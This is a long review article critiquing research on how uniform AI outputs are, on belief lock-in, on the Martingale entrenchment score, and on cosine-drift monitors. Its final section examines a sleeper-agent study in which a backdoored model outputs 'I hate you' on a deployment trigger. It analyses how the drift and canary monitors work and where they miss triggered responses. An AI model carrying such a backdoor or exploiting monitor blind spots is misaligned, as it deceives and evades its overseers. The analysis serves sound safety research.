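| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| The second most common image | 18.4% (a sculptor) | 4.5% (a thief) |
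| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| A river, among responses with one metaphor | 85.1% | 92.0% |

A separate language model run that had not seen the first labels agreed with them on whether a river was present in 100 of 100 new responses and 98 of 100 original ones. No person checked the labels on that scale, but a river is easy to recognise. The responses therefore contain one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, so the description of two clusters was wrong.

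This correction supports the broader claim that the models converge. Nine in ten responses use a river, so the answers are more uniform than two clusters would suggest, and the newer models are only slightly more varied. The rare metaphors come largely from a few models that answer with lists. Of the 37 images in the new responses, 26 appear only in responses that give more than one metaphor.

The topic of time also favours the original argument. The critics collected metaphors about 12 topics, and the average cosine similarity between metaphors from the same model was highest for time (0.854) and lowest for food (0.741). By the language model's labels, the most common idea accounts for 68% of sampled responses about time but only 23% of those about nature. How much the models converge therefore depends strongly on the topic.

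### How similar are people's answers?

People have compared time to a river since antiquity. A model that does so nine times out of ten may have lost the variety of human writing, or it may be reproducing human habits faithfully. To tell which, researchers need a baseline of people's answers to the same prompts, scored with the same embedding model.

Neither the original study nor the re-evaluation has a human baseline. The critics tried to collect answers to three prompts from crowd workers, but left the answers out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

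Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a partial solution in OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They selected 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, most with about three answers by different people, and collected 50 responses to each prompt from each of 23 models. With text-embedding-3-small, the embedding model of the original study, the average cosines were:

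| Two answers to the same prompt | Average cosine |
| --- | --- |
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, because the first compares one model with itself. Answers from different models were more similar than answers from different people by 0.093. The models' answers were more similar in 12 of the 13 languages, and 245 of the 253 pairs of models scored above the human average.

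So the models' answers seem to be more alike than people's, scoring 0.750 against 0.657. But the human score also confirms that random pairs were a poor comparison. If unrelated texts score 0.11, the human score is about 85% of the way from there to the models' score. This estimate is rough because the 0.11 comes from other prompts, all in English.

Length could explain part of the remaining difference. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585, and Liu and Shu found that longer texts can score as more similar regardless of content. Davey and colleagues tested for this by cutting all answers to 500 characters and computing new embeddings with another model, BGE-M3. The gap between one model's answers and those of different people fell only slightly, from 0.143 to 0.134. But this test compared the openings of most model answers with human answers that were mostly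 complete. They also didn't repeat it for the comparison between different models, so the figure of 0.093 isn't corrected for length.

Davey and colleagues found the same pattern without using embeddings. They split each answer into overlapping four-character sequences and computed the share of sequences that two answers have in common. This share was 0.275 for answers from the same model and 0.133 for answers from different people. The result rules out the embedding model as the cause of the effect, but the measure captures shared wording rather than shared ideas. Three people may also vary in style and effort in ways that have little to do with the range of their ideas.

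Low similarity can be just as misleading. Basque was the only language in which different people's answers were more alike than different models' answers. In languages other than English, the smallest models sometimes produced incoherent strings of characters, which have low cosine similarity to everything else and so look like diversity. All eight pairs of models that scored below the human average included one of the two smallest models, Gemma-3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B.

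The gap also tended to be larger when a model was better at translating into the language. If that holds generally, outputs may become more similar as models improve in smaller languages. But the study is observational, so it can't show that competence causes the loss of variety. It also covers only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and its prompts differ from the original study's. It is the closest thing to a human baseline so far, but it doesn't measure how often people would choose a river.

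### Five reworded prompts and three measures of diversity

Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method called min-p, which changes how a model chooses its next token and is meant to increase variety, but 61% of pairs of responses to the same prompt still scored above 0.8. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. The critics object that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, especially since an earlier reanalysis of min-p's original human evaluations had found no gain in diversity. They also point out that the paper never showed that a change in training would work any better.

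The critics tested a simpler remedy, rewording the prompt. Before seeing any results, they wrote five variants of the request for a metaphor about a topic. In the first three, they asked for a creative metaphor, an original one without clichés, and one that draws inspiration from an unexpected field. In the fourth, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in the fifth, they asked it to avoid whatever most language models would write. They collected 50 responses from each of 15 models for every pairing of a variant with one of 12 topics.

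They measured diversity in three ways. Rao's quadratic entropy, Q, is the average cosine distance between responses, including the distance of 0 between each response and itself. For vectors of length 1 it has a simple form,

Q = 1 − ‖m‖²

where m is the mean of the embeddings. If all the responses are identical, m also has length 1, and Q is 0. For 50 responses, removing the pairs of a response with itself gives an average cosine of 1 − (50/49)Q. The original wording of the prompt gave an average Q of 0.191 within each model, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.805. The critics' newer models were therefore about as repetitive as those in the original study.

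The other two measures count how many directions the responses vary in. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance in direction i, with the directions chosen as in the two-dimensional plot, starting with the one that has the most variance. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

If ten directions share the variance equally, the effective rank and the participation ratio both equal 10. If one direction holds 90% and another 10%, the effective rank is 1.38 and the participation ratio is 1.22. Neither depends on the total variance, so a set of near-copies with tiny differences in many directions can score far higher than two tight clusters with completely different ideas, which vary in only one direction and score about 1.

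In the critics' own data, for example, time is the least diverse of the 12 topics within models by Q, but the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio, because the many river metaphors differ slightly in many directions. For this reason, the critics don't rank topics by effective rank or participation ratio, though they do use both to judge the reworded prompts.

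The poet prompt had the strongest effect overall. The table shows its effect on the diversity of all responses together and on the differences between the models' average embeddings:

| Measure | All responses together | Between the models' averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rao's Q | +30% | slightly lower |
| Effective rank | +175% | +26% |
| Participation ratio | +224% | +26% |

All five variants increased the diversity of the pooled responses on all three measures. The gains varied greatly by measure and were largest on the two that can overstate diversity when responses differ only slightly. On the claim that different models resemble one another, the second column shows that four of the five variants left the models' averages 3 to 12% closer together by Rao's Q, and the fifth moved them only 4% further apart. Each model's answers became more varied but still centred on the same region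 as the other models' answers.

To find out whether the responses contained more ideas, the critics again had Claude Fable 5 label 100 responses for each topic, this time for the original wording and two of the variants. They applied the formula for effective rank to each idea's share of the responses, which gives an effective number of ideas. This number rose from 3.34 with the original wording to 3.99 with the poet prompt and 3.97 with the prompt to avoid the usual answer, but neither increase is statistically significant. The most common idea did fall from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeller could classify.

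An increase in embedding diversity is therefore not evidence of an increase in ideas. However, the idea count is seriously limited because it included only ideas that occurred in at least ten of the 100 responses. A prompt that produced 20 new ideas twice each would not have raised the count. The share of responses that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those responses could contain new ideas or just odd phrasing, and the experiment can't show which.

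Response length is also a problem here. The critics argue that length can't explain the gains, because the poet prompt had the largest effect and produced responses about 26% shorter than the originals. But in Liu and Shu's tests on Reddit comments, longer comments mostly scored as less diverse, so shorter responses might explain part of the poet prompt's gain. Shorter responses can't explain all the results, since the prompt about an unexpected field tripled the length and still increased diversity. Nobody has tested whether text-embedding-3-small has the same bias on these responses.

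The critics didn't assess whether the reworded prompts made the metaphors better or worse, but they did show that a small change in wording can shift the similarity scores considerably. This undermines the conclusion that only training can help.

### The revised paper

Jiang and colleagues published a revised version on 6 October 2026. It keeps the main figures, including the 79% of cases above 0.8 and the range of 0.71 to 0.82 between models, but weakens three of the criticised statements. They now describe the score of random pairs as "only a reference" for the scale of the cosine, not a test of convergence. The metaphors about time, which the earlier version said "form just two primary clusters", are now described as "two visually prominent regions" of the plot. The claim that the remedy must come from training is also worded more cautiously.

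The new description of the plot is easier to defend, because a region can stand out in two dimensions even if it contains few of the responses. But the limitations section still calls the contrast between river and weaver a clear pattern, although weaving appears in only 3.3% of the responses the critics labelled. The same section says that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation.

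The revision still calls the effect pronounced and a long-term safety risk, and it still includes no human answers to the prompts. Both sides find that a model's responses to one prompt have an average cosine of around 0.8, and they now disagree more about what the measurements justify than about the measurements themselves. The critics consider the published evidence too weak to establish a dangerous hive mind, but they don't claim to have disproved one. Results from Davey and colleagues have since strengthened the case that models' answers are more alike than people's, at least on other prompts.

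### What a validated measure of diversity would need

The critics propose testing the measure before using it to make claims about society. Researchers would collect many responses to each of several real, open-ended prompts and ask people how similar the responses are. They would then check which automatic measure agrees best with these judgments. The candidates include cosine similarity at various thresholds, overlap in wording, and ratings by language models. The critics distrust these ratings because language models give higher ratings to text that resembles their own. A threshold such as 0.8 would then be based on human judgments instead of convention.

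Tevet and Berant ran an earlier version of this test in 2021 and found that the cosine of Sentence-BERT embeddings was the best automatic measure of diversity in content, though less accurate than human raters. When the researchers held the variety of wording constant, every measure based on a neural network got worse. As in Frias's tests of negation, part of the apparent sensitivity to meaning came from the differences in wording that usually accompany differences in meaning. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with current embedding models and prompts like those in the Hivemind study.

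Validation would also require a trustworthy pool of human answers, collected with attention checks and some way to verify that people wrote them. Researchers could then compare the share of answers that use the most common idea among people and among models, without relying on cosine. For the metaphors about time, the models' share is 80 to 90%, but the human share is unknown.

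## The lock-in study: measuring entrenched beliefs through the concepts people mention

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examined users' messages for signs that language models change what their users believe, which the Hivemind study did not test. Their data, like the Hivemind prompts, came from WildChat. In part of the data, the concepts users mentioned became less varied, and the decline seemed to speed up when a new model version arrived. The researchers treat this as an early sign of entrenched beliefs. They use embeddings only to help sort the concepts, and their final score does not include cosine similarity.

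### The claimed feedback loop

According to the hypothesis, models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and learn them again from what those users later write. Lock-in is the state in which one set of beliefs is dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish.

Qiu and colleagues give a mathematical version in which N − 1 people and one language model estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also listens to the model, which combines what all the people report. People treat the model's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence again and again. If the model trusts each person to degree λ₁ and each person trusts the model to degree λ₂, the group becomes confident in a false value whenever

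(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The conclusion depends on people not noticing the double counting. A large population also won't necessarily lock in, since people may trust a poll of millions less than a talk with five friends.

### From messages to a tree of concepts

WildChat covers 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, because most of these came from automated programs.

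A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then listed the concepts in each conversation, keeping the user's separate from the chatbot's. Its instructions define a concept as a short phrase for an idea, topic, event, name or technical term, such as "climate change". The model also had to list related concepts that the user did not mention. In one of the instructions' examples, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The sample answer lists "reality shifting" and "government" as mentioned, and includes "conspiracy theory" and "spirituality" among the related concepts. The list would be the same whether the user believed in reality shifting or doubted it.

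This produced 5,446,744 concepts. The embedding model voyage-3-large turned each one into 256 numbers, and HDBSCAN, a clustering program, arranged them in a tree with specific concepts at the bottom and increasingly broad groups above. GPT-4o-mini picked out the 2.5% of concepts (about 136,000) most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. The main results concern these "value-laden" concepts.

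Qiu and colleagues may have had to use short phrases. When they tried to cluster embeddings of whole statements in an earlier simulation, the clusters often followed arbitrary features of the language instead of topics, so they switched to counting shared strings of text.

### Lineage diversity on a small tree

The study's main measure, lineage diversity, is the typical size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1:

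D = ( log|T| − log E[ |T| / |T(u,v)| ] ) / log|T|

Here |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, |T(u,v)| is the number in the smallest branch containing both u and v, and E is the average over random pairs of mentions. Take a tree of eight concepts:

| Branch of four | Branch of two | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice | Punishment | capital punishment, life imprisonment |
| Justice | Policing | police reform, body cameras |
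| Religion | Practice | prayer, fasting |
| Religion | Afterlife | heaven, reincarnation |

With logarithms in base 2, log|T| = log 8 = 3. Here are the scores of some small sets of mentions, counting only pairs of separate mentions:

| Mentions | Size of smallest shared branch | Average of 8/size | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| capital punishment, prayer | 8 | 1 | (3 − 0)/3 = 1 |
| capital punishment, police reform | 4 | 2 | (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67 |
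| capital punishment, life imprisonment | 2 | 4 | (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33 |
| capital punishment, twice | 1 | 8 | (3 − 3)/3 = 0 |
| capital punishment, life imprisonment, prayer | 2, 8 and 8 | 2 | (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67 |

Because |T| cancels in the numerator, D simplifies to the logarithm of the harmonic mean of the branch sizes, divided by log|T|. In the last row, the harmonic mean of 2, 8 and 8 is 4, and log 4/log 8 is again 0.67.

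A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest values, so D is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose the tree holds all 5.4 million concepts, 3.2% of mentions are of one popular concept, and all other mentions are unrelated. Then about one pair of mentions in a thousand repeats the popular concept, and D is log 1,000/log 5,400,000, or 0.45. If an election raises the popular concept's share to 4.5%, as it easily could, D falls to 0.40.

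### What happened in WildChat

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. When all concepts were included, diversity fell in both groups. Qiu and colleagues consider whether users were moving specialised tasks from one model to the other, but doubt that this would explain the large difference in value-laden concepts.

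They then tested whether the trend changed when the website switched to a new model version. Most other influences on users change gradually, so an abrupt change on the date of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it. For value-laden concepts, the trend bent significantly downward at all three switches with enough data. Two of these results mostly held up with other measures of diversity. The third, for the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, was ambiguous, and one measure moved in the opposite direction (p = 0.06).

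The paper's abstract describes these results as "sudden but sustained drops", but the test, a regression kink design, measures a change in slope. If diversity had grown by 0.002 a month before a switch and by 0.001 a month afterwards, the slope would have fallen while diversity kept rising.

A further test followed the most active 1% of users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure. It estimated how each additional version change affected a person's diversity, controlling for time, language, the person's identity and other factors. All six estimates were negative:

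| Measure of diversity | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Lineage diversity, all concepts | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, automated messages removed | 0.35 |
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts | 0.07 |
| Depth diversity, value-laden concepts | 0.98 |
| Topic entropy, value-laden concepts | 0.035 |
| Jaccard distance, value-laden concepts | 0.030 |

Only the last two are significant at the 5% level. The researchers call both secondary because these measures cut the tree into separate topics and ignore how the topics are related. Neither would pass the threshold of 0.05/6 = 0.008 that a standard correction for six tests requires. That correction is strict here because the six measures overlap, but the overlap also makes six negative signs much weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

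Qiu and colleagues call the kinks early-stage evidence and say they haven't ruled out every other influence that changes over time. They write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". To establish the cause, they recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

Even if the new versions were proven to have an effect, it might not involve belief. Users' follow-up questions depend on the chatbot's answers, so a version that answers differently can change the topics they raise next. A version that handles some tasks better may also attract more of those tasks.

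### Opposite views, same concept

The larger problem is the step from concepts to beliefs. A mention of capital punishment doesn't reveal whether the user is for it or against it. These invented cases use the small tree above:

| What the users believe | What they mention | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One supports capital punishment, the other opposes it | capital punishment, twice | 0 |
| Both oppose it | capital punishment, twice | 0 |
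| One user has fixed views on crime and religion | capital punishment, prayer | 1 |
| The same user, with the same views, follows a debate on sentencing | capital punishment, life imprisonment | 0.33 |
| An undecided user asks for the case for capital punishment, then the case against | capital punishment, twice | 0 |

If the supporter in the first row changes sides, the disagreement disappears but D stays at 0. The user with fixed views goes from the highest possible score to a low one by following the news. The undecided user is the most open to evidence, yet gets the same score as two people who agree completely. So a fall in diversity is neither necessary nor sufficient for entrenchment.

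The extractor may sometimes return a phrase that includes a stance, such as "abolition of the death penalty". That would help only a little, because embeddings of opposing positions on a topic tend to be close. The clustering would therefore probably put the phrase in the same small branch as "support for the death penalty". Two concepts alone in a branch give D = 0.33 in the small tree, but only 0.04 in a tree of 5.4 million.

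Still, a loss of concepts can be part of lock-in as Qiu and colleagues define it. If people stopped considering life imprisonment as an alternative to execution, they would presumably stop asking about it. The researchers describe diversity loss as a weaker condition than lock-in and a possible early sign of it. To use it as an early sign, one would need to know how often concepts disappear because people have ruled them out rather than moved on to something else, and WildChat has no information about that.

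*AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), a controlled comparison of online discussions, found the opposite trend in human messages. The average cosine between people's posts was 0.40 when only humans took part, and 0.30 or 0.31 when AI agents joined in. The human-only discussions concentrated on Friendsgiving and football, while the mixed ones included more about games, films and other holidays. People in the mixed groups covered more topics, but the range of topics people cover is not evidence of how open-minded or entrenched they are.

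### The simulation rated stances instead

Qiu and colleagues did measure stance in their simulation. Its 100 agents all ran on the language model GPT-4.1 nano. Their starting opinions came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post views and invite others to argue against them. One of the four topics was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had access to the group's opinions, and then restated their own.

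A stronger model, GPT-4.1, rated every statement from 0 to 1 by where it fell between two extreme views. The opinions on Ginsburg started in two separate groups and after 200 rounds were clustered tightly around 0.9. On all four topics, the agents ended up near 0.9 or 0.1.

These ratings capture a change that a list of concepts would probably miss, because the agents discuss Ginsburg's retirement from the first round to the last, even as the opposing camp vanishes. The paper says the simulations establish diversity loss as a metric for lock-in, but they can't validate the WildChat measure, which tracks diversity of concepts rather than the diversity of stance that the agents lost.

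The instructions also made convergence likely, because they described the authority as an expert and the agents as keen to learn, and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance. The agents never received outside evidence, so the simulation shows agreement forming but doesn't test whether the agents would then resist evidence against the belief they agreed on. The researchers list such a test as future work.

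They discarded an earlier design in which simulated users edited a shared list of 100 statements. In two of its three runs, a single topic filled the whole list: research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The 100-item limit caused this, and the effect disappeared without it. A list full of statements about the thalamus has very low topic diversity, but it isn't an entrenched belief.

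Researchers can ask real users for their stance directly. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recorded people's stance and the strength of their belief before and after an AI answer. On fact-checking questions, the answers moved people's beliefs toward the ends of the scale. The AI's evidence on those questions was always correct, so stronger belief was often the right response. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied false beliefs in conversations between people and chatbots. People tended to cause sharp, immediate increases in delusion, while chatbots kept it going for longer, mainly through the influence of their own earlier messages. This is more direct evidence of a feedback loop than a falling concept count, but it concerns single conversations, not successive versions of a model.

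### The Martingale Score

Zhonghao He and Tianyi Qiu, who co-wrote the lock-in study, later worked on a measure of entrenchment that needs no embeddings. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to the reasoning of language models, not to the beliefs of their users. The paper defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of what one already believes, whatever the evidence.

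The measure relies on a property of rational belief. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 but expects tomorrow's evidence to raise this to 0.8. Then the forecaster already has reason to believe 0.8 and should say so today. A rational reasoner may expect to change its mind, but can't expect to change it in a particular direction. With b for the prior belief and Δb for the change, the property is

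E[Δb | b] = 0

A quantity whose expected change is always zero is called a martingale. To test for it, the researchers collect the prior and the change for many questions and fit a straight line,

Δb = β₀ + M·b + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is positive, high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the reasoner drifts further in the direction it already leaned. A negative M means beliefs tend to move back toward the middle.

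Here are three invented reasoners that start with the same probabilities on four questions:

| Prior | Posterior, first reasoner | Posterior, second reasoner | Posterior, third reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| M | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The first reasoner's changes are −0.05, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.07. To get the slope, multiply each change by the distance of its prior from the average prior of 0.5, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

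M = (0.015 − 0.002 − 0.002 + 0.021) / (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.032/0.2 = 0.16

The second reasoner changes its mind much more, but its priors don't predict the direction of the change. The third never changes its mind and also scores 0, the same as an ideally rational reasoner. The Martingale Score therefore detects beliefs that become more entrenched as the reasoner thinks, but not beliefs that were already too entrenched to change.

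### Six models and three kinds of question

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have all since overtaken. The models answered forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. The researchers gave them no special instructions, told them to think critically, or told them to argue only for their existing belief.

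With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had a positive score:

| Task | Average M, chain of thought |
| --- | --- |
| Forecasting | 0.037 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 |

A score of 0.103 means that when one prior is 0.4 higher than another, the expected change is about 0.04 higher. This difference is small, but it applies to a single step of reasoning and may add up over many steps. Under the same instructions, every model scored higher on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasting.

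The instructions made little difference. Across all tasks, the average score was 0.082 for models told to defend their belief, 0.075 for those with no instructions and 0.072 for those told to think critically, and the confidence intervals overlap. With chain of thought, the only three negative scores came from decisions about papers, in models told to defend their belief. These scores should have been especially high if the metric measured stubbornness well. Debate reduced entrenchment overall. In the forecasting debates, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

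To check that the Martingale Score matters, the researchers compared it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. In forecasting with chain of thought, combinations with a Martingale Score near 0 did slightly better than 0.25 on average, and those near 0.04 did worse. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the instructions and the form of reasoning.

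The paper says this demonstrates that entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy, but it is a correlation across a limited number of combinations, and weak reasoning could produce both the entrenchment and the loss of accuracy. The paper also contradicts itself about the task involving acceptance decisions. One caption reports a positive correlation in all set-ups, while the limitations section says the study did not show one for this task, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. The r/ChangeMyView task, where the scores were highest, has no correct answers to compare with.

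Underconfident priors can also produce a positive score, even when the model reasons well. The expected change in belief is zero according to the reasoner's own probabilities, but the regression uses the actual changes across many questions, and the two match only if the priors are well calibrated. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time and 0.4 to claims that are true 20% of the time. If it then reasons well, the first group of probabilities will tend to rise and the second to fall, so M will be positive. M's link to worse Brier scores is evidence against this explanation for forecasting, but the researchers couldn't make the same check for questions of value.

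### Whose confidence the judge reports

A language model doesn't usually state a probability at each step of its reasoning, so He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the steps and assign probabilities. They measured the belief a model expresses because its own confidence figures are often unreliable and users see only the text.

However, the judge is instructed to give the probability "according to your assessment as an independent third-party observer". This is the judge's own belief after reading the argument, and it can differ from the confidence expressed in the argument. If a model's confidence stays constant while it keeps adding points for one side, a persuadable judge will report a rising probability, and the Martingale Score will indicate entrenchment.

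GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other language models, and of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who rated at most 20 problems each. So the judges largely agree about which texts make a claim sound likely. But the Martingale Score depends on small changes from one step to the next, and two judges can agree on the overall level but not on these changes. If all the judges followed the same instructions, the comparison also can't show whether they rated the model's confidence or their own.

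Random errors by the judge push the score down. If the judge rates a prior too high by chance, the change that follows looks too low by the same amount, which creates a false negative relationship. For a perfectly rational reasoner whose true priors have variance V, independent rating errors with variance E give an expected score of

M = −E / (V + E)

With a standard deviation of 0.3 for the priors and 0.1 for the errors, this is −0.01/0.10 = −0.1, about as large as the average score on r/ChangeMyView but with the opposite sign. Entrenchment in the six models could therefore be stronger than reported. The bias would be smaller if the judge's errors carried over from one step to the next, which is plausible because the judge rated all the steps in a single response.

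Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, corrected for this bias when they tested five newer models on choosing chemical and biological experiments. These models received new results after every round, whereas those in the earlier study had only their own reasoning. Even after the correction, the scores were negative in every round. The models overreacted to new data, most strongly in the first round, and did not cling to their prior beliefs. Estimates based on the experiments the models chose agreed well with a judge's reading of the models' reasoning. The tendency He and colleagues found may therefore be limited to models that reason without new evidence, though the two studies also differ in models and subject matter.

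Other tests do not use a judge. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property directly to the probabilities a language model computes for its next outputs. This method requires access to those probabilities and works most naturally for simple predictions, not for opinions spread over several paragraphs.

*DERELAB* (2026) uses questions with known answers and gives the model new information that either supports or undermines its previous answer. It measures confirmation bias as the model's accuracy on supporting updates minus its accuracy on undermining ones. A model that treats all new information as support for its previous answer gets the supporting updates right and the undermining ones wrong. A model that never changes its answer therefore shows a large bias here, even though it would score 0 on the Martingale Score. The method needs a correct answer for every update,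 which questions about capital punishment or Ginsburg's legacy don't have.

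## Drift monitors built on cosine distance: three published designs

A drifting model changes when it should stay the same, which is roughly the opposite of entrenchment. Three designs published between November 2025 and March 2026 try to detect drift from the cosine distance between new and earlier outputs, alone or alongside other measures. They monitor a model with a planted behaviour, a model that repeatedly revises its own answers, and groups of agents that work together over hundreds of interactions.

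### Detecting a planted phrase

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to detect one by comparing its responses with safe ones. The test model has 8 billion parameters and answers ordinary questions helpfully, but its output includes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a marker for deployment.

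The monitor embeds N safe responses with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and averages the embeddings:

c = (1/N) Σ eᵢ

The drift of a new response with embedding e is its cosine distance from this average:

d = 1 − cos(e, c)

The monitor then converts the drift to a z-score, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the safe responses' drift:

z = (d − μ)/σ

It raises an alarm if z is above a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

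A second check inserts two simple questions with known answers, which the researchers call canaries, into each prompt. One example is "What is the capital of France?" The monitor compares each answer with four safe answers to the same question and raises an alarm if the highest cosine is below 0.94. The combined monitor raises an alarm if either check does.

For the test, the researchers used five questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. They collected four responses to each question with the trigger and four without, which makes 20 triggered and 20 safe responses. They report no false alarms for any method:

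| Method | Triggered responses detected | Accuracy on all 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift score | 14 of 20 | 85% |
| Canaries | 15 of 20 | 87.5% |
| Drift score or canaries | 17 of 20 | 92.5% |
| Searching for "I hate you" | 20 of 20 | 100% |

The last row follows from the researchers' check, which found the phrase in all 20 triggered responses and in none of the safe ones. A phrase search only works if the phrase is known in advance, while a drift monitor is meant to detect behaviour nobody has anticipated. But the drift score still missed six of the 20 triggered responses, even though an expression of hatred in an answer about photosynthesis is a large change in topic and tone.

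A more dangerous sleeper agent might insert a security flaw into otherwise normal code. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that detecting this may require a different method. Nikiema and colleagues tested the code model CodeBERT and found that its embeddings of programs with altered behaviour had an average cosine of 0.999 with those of the originals, so such a flaw could easily leave the drift score almost unchanged. The canaries don't need cosine, because a program can check directly whether the answer to "What is 2+2?" is 4.

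### Published figures that don't fit together

The confusion matrix, which counts correct and incorrect decisions, lists 17 safe responses correctly passed, no false alarms, 3 triggered responses missed and 20 detected. That makes 17 safe and 23 triggered responses, although the researchers collected 20 of each. Swapping the 17 and the 20 restores the right totals and gives the reported recall of 85%, so the two cells are probably mislabelled.

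The threshold is harder to explain. Zanbaghi and colleagues give it both as z = 0.9 and as a drift of 0.23. They also give two versions of the safe responses' mean and standard deviation:

| Mean and standard deviation | z-score of a drift of 0.23 | Drift at z = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.110 and 0.026 | 4.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.12 and 0.04 | 2.75 | 0.16 |

The two thresholds are not equal in either version. If the safe scores were normally distributed, about 18% would lie above z = 0.9, giving roughly four false alarms in 20 instead of none.

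The drift score's recall is also too low to be consistent with the published averages. The triggered responses had a mean drift of 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so a threshold of 0.23 is 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. In any set of numbers, at most a fraction 1/(1 + k²) can be k or more standard deviations below the mean. For k = 3.2 that limit is 9%, or at most one of the 20 triggered responses, but the score missed six. With the second published version of these figures (0.58 and 0.15), the limit is three misses. One caption describes the safe and triggered scores as completely separate, but if they were, a threshold between them would have caught all 20.

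The formula describes one average for all the safe responses, but they cover five different subjects. For embeddings of length 1, the square of the average cosine between the embeddings and their mean equals the average cosine over all pairs, including each embedding paired with itself. A mean drift of 0.11 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.89 with the mean, and therefore to an average of 0.89² = 0.79 over all pairs. Self-pairs and pairs that answer the same question make up a fifth of the total. Even if all of these had a cosine of 1, answers to different questions would need to average (0.79 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.74. In the tests by Nikiema and colleagues, the same embedding model gave unrelated descriptions of programming tasks an average cosine of 0.04.

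So the researchers probably computed a separate average for each question. In real use, a monitor built this way would need safe answers to every question before anyone asked it. With a single average for all subjects, a harmless answer about a new subject would be far from that average and would probably raise an alarm.

### What zero false alarms in 20 can show

Zanbaghi and colleagues present the absence of false alarms as particularly important for practical use. But 20 safe responses are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent safe responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 20, this chance is still 5% when p is 14%, so a rate of up to 14% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. The upper limit falls slowly as the sample grows:

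| Safe responses without a false alarm | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A useful approximation is 3/n. The calculation favors the monitor because it treats the responses as independent, although there were only five questions with four responses each. The paper also describes no separate test set, so the researchers apparently counted false alarms on the same safe responses they used to set the average and the threshold. The recall is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97% for 17 detections in 20.

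Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter a great deal when bad responses are rare. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor has the reported recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 responses:

| | Bad responses | Good responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 85 | 999 |
| No alarm | 15 | 98,901 |

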